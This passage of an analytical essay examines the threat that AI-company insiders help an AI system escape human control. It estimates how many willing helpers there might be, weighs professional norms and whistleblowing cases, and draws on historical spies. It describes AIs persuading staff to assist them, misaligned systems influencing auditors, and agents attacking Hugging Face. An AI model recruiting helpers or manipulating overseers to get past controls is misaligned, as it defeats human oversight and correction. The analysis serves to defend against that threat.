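But signing a petition is lawful and takes a minute. When participants could raise more money for the cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times, the AI's persuasion added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was left out. The participants were also paid to take the survey, so they had a reason to keep talking. In the debating research, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, but giving to charity is also respectable. Neither team asked anyone to break an employer's rules or risk prison.

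The experiments show directly that an AI can strengthen a conviction and make an effective request. It could probably also create a sense of emergency, make a step seem to require less sacrifice than it does, answer doubts about its character and argue that lawful routes have failed. Some student volunteers left a robot running after it begged them to, which shows that even a short plea can work when helping requires little sacrifice. An AI cannot lower the real penalty for helping it, though it can play the penalty down. It also cannot easily give someone a circle of like-minded colleagues unless it talks to several such people and introduces them to one another.

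Someone the AI persuades with lies is not a willing collaborator, but the company's loss is the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention the related danger that misaligned systems could influence the judgement of people auditing them.

### An estimate with one large unknown

The expected number of willing helpers in a group is a product of four factors:

people in the group × share holding the view × share of those who would act × share of those with useful access.

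| Factor | What is known |
|---|---|
| People in the group | A company can count its staff. |
| Share holding the view | Polls measure some related opinions among the public. For AI developers there is only Andrew Critch's recollection, which gives 1 to 10% for a broader group. |
| Share of those who would act | This is a guess. Research on terrorism offers only distant comparisons. |
| Share of those with useful access | A company can count who has access, but it does not know whether believers are more likely than others to have it. |

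Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 5% of them hold the view, 1 in 1,000 of those would act, and a fifth of those who would act have useful access. The expected number of helpers is 0.05, so about one such company in twenty would have one. If the share holding the view is between 1% and 10%, and the share of those who would act is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected number is between 0.001 and 1. Most of that thousandfold range comes from the share who would act, which nobody has measured.

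A second example starts with 2,000 people who already have sensitive access. If each has an independent chance *p* of being willing to help, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − (1 − p)^2000.

The following figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk. The last column assumes that 5% of the 2,000 hold a relevant belief and that only believers would help.

| Chance that each person is willing | Expected number willing | Chance of at least one | Share of believers who would have to be willing |
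|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | about 2% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | about 18% | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | about 86% | 1 in 50 |

The result changes from unlikely to very likely within a range that no survey could narrow down. Researchers would need honest answers from many thousands of people with this kind of access to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, and the few willing to help an AI would have the most reason to lie.

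The radicalisation figures do not settle the matter either, because they give very different estimates. If 100 of the 2,000 people were believers and acted at the rate calculated for people who felt a duty of jihad, 1 in 750, the chance of at least one helper would be about 12%. At the QAnon rate, it would be about 1 in 6,400. Recorded rates of betrayal by trusted insiders would be a closer comparison than either.

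The 86% in the worst row of the table is the chance that a willing person exists. It doesn't account for whether that person would act or whether their help would change anything.

### One helper or many

If each of the 2,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing, an AI that needs one helper will probably have one available. The chance that there are enough falls to about 5% if it needs five helpers, and to roughly 1 in 20,000 if it needs ten. A rule that requires two people to approve a step helps protect the company because it raises the number of helpers the AI needs.

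These figures treat helpers as interchangeable, which they often are not. Ten sympathisers in the marketing department may help an AI less than one person who can change its access. The relevant group may therefore be much smaller than 2,000. If only 50 people could take the step the AI needs, the chance that at least one of them is willing falls from 86% to about 5%.

An AI that needed mass support, for instance to keep its computers running against a government's wishes, would depend much more on average opinion. A ten-point shift in the views of millions of people could decide the outcome, which one fanatic would hardly affect. The American public's growing hostility to AI would be an obstacle to that plan, but it would do little to stop a single employee with the right access from helping an AI.

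### Why willingness may cluster

The calculation for 2,000 people assumes that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's. But people who work together share friends, managers, rumours and arguments, and at an AI company they may spend all day talking to the same model. McCauley and Moskalenko cite Mohammed Hafez's finding that the great majority of foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups.

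If willing people cluster in teams, a lone helper is less likely and a group of helpers is much more likely. Suppose the 2,000 people work in 200 teams of ten, and each team has a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone in it is willing; otherwise nobody in it is. The expected number of willing people is still two, but the chance that there are any falls from 86% to about 18%. If there are any, there are at least ten, and they work together. They may be the people who review one another's changes and would normally report one another.

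Real teams will fall between these extremes. Colleagues can also talk one another out of a bad idea, and one sceptic in a team of ten might stop the other nine.

A shared event could raise all sympathisers' willingness to act at once. If a company announced that it would delete a model many of its staff believed was conscious, people who had never discussed the matter might become more willing to act in the same week. A low rate measured in an ordinary month would then be a poor guide to the risk that week.

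## What professional norms do inside AI companies

Besides the law and the chance of getting caught, a sympathiser who works at an AI company thinks about his colleagues' respect, his reputation in a small field and his own idea of how a good engineer behaves. Professional norms are shared standards of conduct in an occupation, which people uphold through training, conscience and their judgement of one another. They probably do a lot to stop employees from secretly helping an AI system, because most employees want the controls to work, but it is much less clear that they would stop someone who thinks the controls are wrong.

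### How norms hold people back

Professional norms affect who joins a company. Managers choose applicants who seem to share its aims, and people apply where they expect to fit in. Training then gives employees habits, such as asking a colleague to review code changes, until skipping them feels wrong. In time the work becomes part of how they see themselves, and an engineer who helped a model escape would have to stop thinking of himself as a good security engineer. Colleagues' disapproval is a further restraint, and so is reputation, because the leading companies hire from one another and a former teammate's opinion can decide who gets the next job.

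A rough inequality shows how these restraints combine. Suppose an employee thinks that secretly helping an AI would do an amount of good *B*. Let *p* be the chance that others find out, *F* the formal punishment, *D* the cost of colleagues' disapproval and a ruined reputation, and *G* the guilt he would feel even if nobody ever knew. He holds back when

p × (F + D) + G > B.

If he is sure that nobody will find out, *p* is zero and guilt is the only restraint left. Guilt is therefore the most important restraint on acts that are hard to detect, such as failing to mention a warning. It is also the restraint that moral conviction weakens most. Someone who thinks a model is suffering may feel guilty about obeying his employer, in which case *G* is negative and his conscience pushes him to act.

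An employee who wants to help an AI system against human control will fear disapproval less if he expects some colleagues to agree with him, and he may have grounds to expect that. Staff from several leading companies attended the 2025 symposium on worthy successors. In the essay that Slashdot quotes, Jaron Lanier described a feeling among AI researchers that people who favour humans over AI have caught a "reprehensible mind virus". At a dinner where most guests felt that way, someone who defended the off switch would face disapproval. In the same essay, Richard Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He was questioning the assumption that people should control AI, and he did not suggest disabling any company's off switch. Still, a young researcher can hear doubts about shutdown from one of the most respected people in the field.

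Colleagues' actions may influence people more than their opinions do. In one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were the strongest electric shocks available. When two supposed fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. Refusing was right in that case, but seeing others defy an authority could also make it easier to defy one for a bad cause.

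### Officials who disagree with their orders

Researchers who study government have long asked why officials carry out policies when nobody can watch them all day. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates wrote that such an official can work, shirk because he would rather rest or dislikes the policy, or sabotage the policy by putting effort into defeating it. They combined computer simulations with surveys, administrative records and observations of public employees, including police officers and social workers. Most employees worked hard, and sabotage was rare. Supervisors' power to punish explained little of this. Employees' liking for the job they had joined to do mattered more, as did the influence of their colleagues and the public they served.

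These findings are reassuring for an AI company with the right staff, but less so for a team whose members have come to doubt the controls, because closer supervision would not make up for their doubts. The findings also concern everyday effort in agencies whose staff mostly accepted the agency's purpose. They show that sabotage is uncommon, but a company with thousands of employees needs to know whether it has even one saboteur. Shirking out of disagreement may be more relevant. An employee who reads a model's logs for signs of trouble could stop looking carefully, and his manager might never be able to tell whether he disagreed with the work or was just tired.

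In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), Rosemary O'Leary studied officials who did resist. She used the term "guerrilla government" for career officials working against their superiors' wishes, usually without resigning and often in secret. They leak documents, brief campaigners and legislators, and delay or ignore orders. In one of her cases, officials in Nevada worked with environmental groups without their superiors' knowledge because wetlands they were responsible for were drying out. Congress eventually passed a law allowing the government to buy water for the wetlands.

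O'Leary found that guerrillas' motives and merits varied widely. Many people would admire the Nevada officials, but she found that some guerrillas who felt sure they were serving the public were badly wrong. Her cases also show that professional commitment can cause defiance as well as prevent it. A biologist may resist his agency because he takes protecting wildlife more seriously than his superiors do. By analogy, the employee most troubled by an AI company's treatment of its models could be the specialist it hired to think about their welfare.

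Most of the experienced public managers O'Leary consulted thought dissent was useful if handled well. They advised leaders to listen, offer several ways to object and make the limits clear. This advice suits AI companies, with one reservation. Legislators or courts could have reversed most of what her guerrillas achieved, but it may be impossible to recover a model that has escaped and copied itself.

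### When a believer accepts the code

The central difficulty is that a norm has most hold over people who accept its purpose. Many professional codes also rank the public good above the employer, so that an engineer will not hide a dangerous fault because a manager told him to. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, makes the public good the primary consideration in its 2018 code of ethics. Under that code, members may have to blow the whistle if their leaders will not deal with a risk of harm. A believer could accept all of this and reason as follows:

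1. A professional should put the public good above the employer's interests.
2. Freeing this AI would serve the public good, because the AI is itself one of those who matter or because it would govern better than people do.
3. The employer's controls prevent it.

Therefore he should get around the controls.

The ACM's code refers to human well-being, so it doesn't support anyone who would give up humanity for something they consider better. An AI-rights advocate could find a little more support in it by arguing that "society" will one day include AI systems. But the code's wording is unlikely to change the mind of anyone who has already decided.

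Rules about means may work better than rules about goals, because people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree not to deceive one another. The ACM's code requires a member who breaks a rule he considers unethical to think about the consequences and accept responsibility for the action. An employee who secretly gives a model more access and lets his colleagues believe it was a mistake does not meet that requirement, whatever he hopes to achieve.

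Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave a reason for restraint that even a confident believer should take seriously. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), they pointed out that if any one of many people can take a step alone, it will happen whenever the most optimistic of them is in favour. Suppose 100 employees could each release a certain model, the model does not deserve it, and each employee has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it does. The chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is

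1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

An employee who finds that he alone thinks a model is worthy should therefore suspect that he is mistaken.

A whistleblower may also be alone and mistaken, but when he goes to a regulator or a journalist, other people can check his judgement before anything irreversible happens. A secret release takes the decision away from them. The argument therefore counts heavily against secret help and much less against open dissent.

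It fails with someone who has a reason to ignore his colleagues' judgement. If he thinks prejudice in favour of humans has corrupted their thinking, he won't treat their disagreement as evidence about the model. The talk of a "mind virus" that Lanier reported supplies such a reason.

### Licences, oaths and expulsion

Doctors and nuclear reactor operators face stronger professional discipline than AI researchers do.

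| | Doctors in the US | Reactor operators in the US | Staff of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | State licence, after medical school, examinations and supervised practice | Personal federal licence, after training, a written examination and an operating test | No licence |
| **Oath or code** | An oath at most medical schools | Legal duties that come with the licence | Voluntary codes and company policy |
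| **Who can expel** | State medical board | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The employer, from that company only |
| **Afterwards** | Cannot lawfully practise in that state | Cannot operate a reactor | Can join or start another AI company |

A profession's power to expel members probably matters more than its oath. A doctor who loses her licence can no longer use a decade of training. The ACM can end someone's membership, but nobody needs to be a member to train a model. A licence also helps a doctor resist pressure. If her hospital wants her to cut corners, she can reply that she would lose her licence, which her manager has to take seriously, whereas an AI engineer can only say that he disagrees.

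David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn of 2026 and argued that AI companies should be run more like nuclear power plants. He wanted layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error does not lead to disaster (Bloomberg, *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). He said that AI companies do not know how to work this way, "but other people do". Robinson was concerned with mistakes rather than disloyalty, but the same redundancy would also make it harder for an employee to deliberately help an AI against human control.

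Licensing AI researchers would not remove the central difficulty, which is that they disagree about whether they are making tools, colleagues or successors. Doctors broadly agree that medicine is for the patient, but AI researchers would struggle to write an oath that all of them could sincerely take. A successionist who was willing to lie would still swear to serve humanity, so such an oath would exclude only the honest ones.

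Medicine offers a useful model for people whose conscience conflicts with their orders. In many places a doctor may refuse to perform a procedure she thinks is wrong if she does so openly and does not abandon the patient, but she may not pretend to perform it. An AI company could let an employee who thinks retraining is cruel ask for other work on similar terms, so that he has an option besides obedience and sabotage.

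### Blake Lemoine at Google

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, is the nearest known case to a committed insider acting for an AI. His job included testing LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language. He told the Washington Post, "I know a person when I talk to it" (quoted in Metz 2022, *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?*). He said LaMDA wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it and to treat it as an employee, not as property.

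Blake Lemoine first presented his case that LaMDA was sentient to Google executives, who rejected it. He then looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA and gave a US senator's office documents that he said were evidence of religious discrimination at Google. The company put him on paid leave in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality. He published his conversations with LaMDA. Google fired him in July, saying he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies, and called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded".

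Lemoine had the conviction and some access, and he was willing to break company rules. But nobody has reported that he tried to copy LaMDA, change its permissions or interfere with its monitoring. He put his effort into persuading people, and he was open about what he wanted.

His colleagues' disagreement did not change his mind, but it left him without allies. According to the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, he wrote to a mailing list of about 200 people at Google just before he lost access to his account. He told them that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take good care of it while he was away, but nobody replied.

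An employee who made Lemoine's claim today might get a warmer response. Metz quoted academics who thought LaMDA no more sentient than a rock, but even in 2022 some prominent researchers were less dismissive. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that year that current technology might be "slightly conscious". Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, briefly believed that his singing robot was sentient while he was playing in a band with it, but rejected the idea a few minutes later. Since then Anthropic has hired staff to study the welfare of its models. An employee with Lemoine's worry could take it to them, which might keep him within the rules. It might also strengthen his belief, since colleagues would now take the idea seriously.

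### Posts about succession at xAI

Michael Druggan left Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025 after posting in favour of a worthy successor to humanity. Tech Issues Today reported that xAI had fired him, and that he attributed the separation to posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". When another user wrote that they would prefer their child to live, he had replied "Selfish tbh". He also argued that if a future AI mattered morally 10^100 times as much as one person, trying to prevent its creation would be very selfish, even if the AI endangered him and those he loved.

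Neither account of Druggan's departure alleges that he broke a control, leaked anything or helped an AI system. Both come from small outlets that rely largely on social media posts, and xAI does not appear to have given a detailed explanation. Musk responded to the news with "Philosophical disagreements", according to PupuWeb. Druggan later said that he was not anti-human and did not want extinction, though he still thought superintelligence was worth the risk.

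Ordinary norms may do little to restrain someone who reasons from his number. Someone who gave only a 1 in 10^90 chance that an AI would have such significance would still put its expected significance at 10^10 humans, more than everyone alive. No punishment or disapproval could outweigh that. But the number is no guide to what to do, because releasing the wrong AI could prevent the valuable one from ever existing.

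If xAI dismissed Druggan because it no longer trusted him with its systems, the dismissal ended whatever access he had. It also gave anyone who shared his views a reason to keep quiet. If a company punishes an opinion, its employees will voice it less often, but just as many may still hold it. Managers and colleagues then lose the chance to argue with those employees and perhaps talk them out of something rash.

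Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported a lawsuit by a second former xAI engineer, Devin Kim. He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected safety while developing its chatbot Grok. He says he was about to present on safety to the company's leaders. If his account is true, an employee could lose his job at xAI for wanting too much control over AI as well as for seeming to want too little, so employees were safest keeping their views on the subject to themselves.

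### Jacob Coxon's open resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a useful contrast. He believed his employer's work might kill everyone and had inside access, but he used only open and lawful means.

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that he discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was about where the race would lead, so he did not need to reveal any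 secrets to make it.

Jacob Coxon closed with an appeal to professional standards, asking fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Engineers are supposed to understand what they build, so an engineer can find that question uncomfortable without sharing Coxon's politics.

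Two senior colleagues supported him publicly without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Staff at Anthropic could therefore criticise the whole enterprise in public and keep their jobs. Coxon told TIME that OpenAI was more guarded, partly because so much leaked that people were reluctant to speak candidly. Leaks can therefore discourage open discussion, even though such discussion makes leaking less necessary.

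Someone who resigns in protest gives up the access and secrecy that a willing collaborator would need. Public critics are therefore unlikely to be collaborators, and a company that treats them as suspects may teach everyone else to be less open. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, groups Coxon's public departure with Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024. By 2026, public resignation was a well-known and fairly respectable way for AI researchers to object.

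### Warnings that nobody acted on

Being able to dissent openly restrains people only if they think dissent can work. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported the exchange in the New York Times, which had seen the messages. Two employees said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers brushed them aside or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took all such reports seriously and had internal channels for them, but needed to move faster.

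The Times did not show that the extra monitoring would have prevented the attack, and executives at any large company reject many warnings that turn out to be mistaken. But these warnings were about what went wrong, and employees who raised a concern through the proper channel and then saw what they had warned about happen have good reason to doubt that the channel works.

The two employees wanted tighter control of AI. A colleague who worried about the AI itself could also conclude from their experience that lawful means had failed, since a company that would not delay a test for its own security would probably not delay one for the sake of a model's feelings. That conclusion is one of the steps from sympathy for an AI to secretly helping it, and managers can unintentionally provide evidence for it.

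Outsiders had similar trouble. Patrick Wardle, a security analyst at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, told Frenkel and colleagues that his team's report of a serious flaw sat in OpenAI's official programme until he directly contacted friends at the company and its head of security. They responded quickly.

OpenAI's record improved in at least one respect in late September 2026, when it announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. An employee deciding whether to speak up would probably find that decision more persuasive than any reporting policy.

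Less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. All three feared that the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

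In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin found the reasons given to the three researchers for their firings weak, and noted that the reasons differed even though all three meetings took place at the same time. He also mentioned Wall Street Journal reporting that the firings grew out of a leak investigation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The effect on the remaining staff may depend little on who is right, because they also have to guess what the three did wrong, and cautious people who don't know what is prohibited will avoid anything that might be.

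The law does not fill the gap. California requires companies to report critical AI incidents, but the threshold is so high that OpenAI's 2026 incidents did not meet it, according to NPR. California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. A court may eventually decide whether that is true, but a lawsuit after an accident comes too late to help the person who tried to prevent it.

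In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and talk to its researchers. This gives employees someone to talk to who does not report to their manager. But Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings. If an employee told Apollo about a hidden problem, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

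### If the safety-minded leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, many of whom he had trained or influenced. Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said he had once played down the dangers so that he could keep doing work he loved. He also conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. He used the letter to recruit for LawZero, a non-profit he runs that is trying to build safer AI.

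The argument against leaving is that the companies would lose the employees most likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its most energetic critics. For institutional controls, the critics' other role is to notice when a colleague does something he should not. If *n* members of a team would report such a thing, and each has an independent chance *r* of noticing it, the chance that someone reports it is

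1 − (1 − r)^n.

If *r* is 50%, the chance is 94% with four such people, 75% with two and 50% with one. The first departures make little difference, but the last one reduces the chance from 50% to zero.

This calculation assumes that their replacements would not report anything. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described a similar fear among safety researchers he knows, who think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. But some replacements may be just as careful, and a company that loses its best-known safety staff may tighten its rules to reassure customers and regulators.

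Bengio's side can reply, as Hirschman also discussed, that a critic who never leaves can become harmless. Managers get used to his objections and grow fond of him, and everyone else takes his presence as a sign that somebody has considered the moral question. A respected safety team may similarly make a dangerous project look responsible and help the company hire people who would otherwise have stayed away. Coxon gave some support to this view when he told TIME that many colleagues who shared his fears had become somewhat fatalistic. He said they avoided drawing attention to themselves and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

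Staying and leaving can also reinforce each other. Wiblin argues that AI companies listen to their staff partly because they are afraid of losing them, and an employee's threat to resign is more credible if others have already resigned. Bengio's appeal could therefore strengthen the position of people who ignore it and stay, until too few of them are left to object. Benton took a third course by leaving Anthropic for METR, where he can keep examining AI companies from outside, although he will see only what they agree to show him.

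Money affects whether employees stay, resign or break a rule. Anthropic's stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 made many of its employees millionaires and some of them billionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Employees whose shares have not yet vested have a strong reason to stay and avoid trouble. Those who are already rich can afford to resign over a principle, but they can also better afford to be fired for breaking a rule, so dismissal is a weaker threat to the long-serving staff who may have the most access.

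If safety-minded staff left an AI company, the chance that some employee would willingly help an AI against human control could rise or fall. Successionists and accelerationists would have fewer colleagues inclined to challenge them, and might come to think that everyone agreed with them. But in Field's small survey of experts, safety researchers were the group most open to the idea that AI systems deserve moral concern, so some of those who left might be people whom a suffering model could have moved to help it. The departures would probably have a larger effect on whether such help was noticed, because fewer people would be reading the logs closely and asking awkward questions.

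## What is known about ideological insiders in other institutions

Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories impose stricter discipline than any AI company. They investigate applicants, warn employees that disclosing secrets can mean prison, and surround them with colleagues who take the rules seriously. A few employees have still broken those rules because of their beliefs. Their cases are the best evidence of which safeguards can fail when an insider has strong beliefs and something valuable to give.

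### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave the Soviet Union the principle of the plutonium bomb. He became a communist about ten years before he had secrets to pass on. Max Perutz, a scientist whom Britain interned at the same time as Fuchs, wrote in the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* that Fuchs first supported Germany's Social Democrats, but their opposition to the Nazis was weak, so he joined the Communist Party.

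Klaus Fuchs fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic weapons project in 1941. Late that year, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he contacted an exiled German communist and offered the Soviets information, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. He thought they had a right to know about the bomb. He said he believed Russia was building a new world and that he wanted to be part of it, according to a 1950 court report that Bill Downs CBS (2017) reproduces.

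Fuchs kept his duty to his colleagues separate from his cause, rather than arguing himself out of that duty. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes him as saying he had used Marxist philosophy to set up "two separate compartments" in his mind, one in which he allowed himself friendships and kindness and another for the cause. He called this "controlled schizophrenia".

Klaus Fuchs's help to the Soviets grew by stages. In the extract The National Archives published as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had meant only to tell them that work on a bomb was under way, but they asked for details and he agreed. After the war he worked at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, where he began to hold some information back. He wrote of "inner struggles" and of English people he met there whose decency impressed him. His colleagues' example weakened his conviction, but by then he had already passed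 on what he considered the worst of the information.

After Klaus Fuchs was arrested in February 1950, the FBI interviewed people who had known him at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, who ran its theoretical division, said he had regarded Fuchs as absolutely loyal and no longer knew whom he could trust. Richard Feynman had talked with Fuchs almost every night, including about politics and security, but could not remember any of his opinions. Victor Weisskopf recalled one faint sign, that when a colleague criticised the Russians, Fuchs would say there was another side to it.

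Martin Deutsch told the FBI that almost every scientist at Los Alamos had discussed what to do with the bomb. Some said that if Washington would not inform the Russians, scientists should do so themselves. Deutsch knew of only one person who stayed out of these discussions, Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Anyone looking for a spy by listening for disloyal talk would have overlooked Fuchs and suspected his colleagues.

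The discussions also suggest that Fuchs could find some support for his actions in his own profession. Many physicists believed that scientists should share discoveries across borders. A press correspondent told the FBI that Bethe had said off the record that he sympathised with Fuchs's attitude because a scientist works for the world. This is hearsay, and Bethe passed no secrets, but it shows how a scientist could justify breaking the norm of secrecy by appealing to the norm of sharing discoveries.

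MI5 had reviewed Fuchs's record when he went to Harwell, including allegations that he had been a communist before the war, and found nothing incriminating. American codebreakers exposed him by deciphering Soviet messages. He denied everything when an interrogator confronted him in December 1949, then confessed a month later and said his conscience had compelled him. He had spied for about seven years. He received the maximum sentence of 14 years and moved to East Germany after his release. His arrest shook atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States, according to *What's the context sentencing of atomic spy Klaus Fuchs 1 March 1950* (2020).

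### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall was also passing secrets from Los Alamos, and neither man knew about the other. *Bombshell* (Albright and Kunstel, 1997) tells his story. Hall arrived at the laboratory at 18, straight from Harvard. He already had left-wing sympathies, but he acted because he came to believe, while at Los Alamos, that an American monopoly of atomic weapons would be dangerous after the war, particularly if an economic depression changed the country's politics. In October 1944, on leave in New York, he approached the Soviets with the help of a college friend.

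Hall thought he was helping to prevent a catastrophe, so he saw no conflict between spying and acting as a responsible scientist. His colleagues knew him as a gifted and rather unruly young man, and none of them is known to have realised that he was a spy. He passed information to Soviet intelligence in 1944 and 1945 and had some contact with it after the war.

The deciphered messages also led the FBI to Hall. He admitted nothing when agents questioned him in 1951, and prosecutors could not use the messages in court without revealing that the United States had broken the code. He was never charged and had a long career as a biophysicist, much of it in Cambridge, England. In the 1990s, after the US government published the messages, he wrote that he had been immature, far too sure of himself, and wrong about the nature of the Soviet state.

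### Ana Montes

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which provides intelligence to the US military. The main public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). While at graduate school between 1982 and 1984, she came to believe that her government was killing innocent people in Nicaragua, where it was backing the Contra rebels. Most of the students and professors around her also considered US policy there unjust.

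In the summer of 1984, a fellow student who had heard Montes's views asked whether she would translate some news articles about Nicaragua for friends. The translations were actually for a Cuban intelligence officer. Over dinner that December, Montes agreed without hesitation to help. She worked at the Justice Department, where she had little access to useful secrets, and joined the DIA the following year. She always denied that the Cubans had told her to apply there, although her lawyer said during plea negotiations that they had. Either way, she was willing to help before she had the access that made her valuable.

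Montes knew she was breaking the law, but thought moral principle came first. She told investigators that she had to help "or I could not live with myself". She said that she worked with the Cubans, never for them, and would have refused payment. The review's explanation includes an immature wish to retaliate against authority. Investigators reached that judgement after her arrest, and it is hard to know how many loyal analysts would have fitted the same description.

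Around the time Ana Montes left the Justice Department, an official there suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy on Nicaragua. When an investigator asked her about it, she answered that citizens have a right to disagree with their government. That was true, and most people who gave the same answer would have been loyal. A DIA employee raised a concern about her in 1996, but a security review found too little to justify pursuing it. Co-workers thought her aloof and nicknamed her "la otra", the outsider. Meanwhile, her managers praised and promoted her, and she received a national award for intelligence work.

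FBI agents arrested Ana Montes on 21 September 2001, and a court sentenced her to 25 years. She left prison in January 2023. A counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

Of the three, only Fuchs described a long struggle between his cause and his loyalty to the people around him. Hall and Montes believed that their duty, properly understood, required them to act. This fits research suggesting that professional norms do least to restrain people who reject the purpose those norms serve.

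### Why colleagues did not stop them

Managers at some institutions find it hard to imagine that their own staff could betray them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) examines failures at nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and other guarded organisations. Managers at casinos and diamond mines assume that some workers will steal. In organisations that regard their staff as a carefully screened elite, praising loyalty raises morale, but managers can come to believe that serious betrayal happens only elsewhere.

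Bunn and Sagan connect this with the "halo effect", in which people assume that a colleague they like must also be trustworthy. One of their examples is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, in October 1984. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials wanted to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. Two of the guards, including her personal favourite, later killed her.

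Gandhi had good reason to keep her Sikh guards. Nearly all of them were loyal, and treating every member of a community as a suspect does harm. Her security staff's mistake was to plan only for an attack from outside. They could have guarded against betrayal by any bodyguard without singling out Sikhs.

An institution can also fail to act on obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombers in front of his colleagues before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. All his formal evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of people with his skills, and he was about to move to another base, where others would have to deal with him. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Hasan's statements went far beyond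 Montes's criticism of policy, but the people who heard them had little to gain by reporting him.

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The study looked only at saboteurs, so it does not show how many harmless employees had worried their colleagues just as much. In 92% of the cases, the sabotage followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. Insiders who act out of conviction and have no grievance against their employer are harder to recognise. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working at the DIA, said the agency had treated her well.

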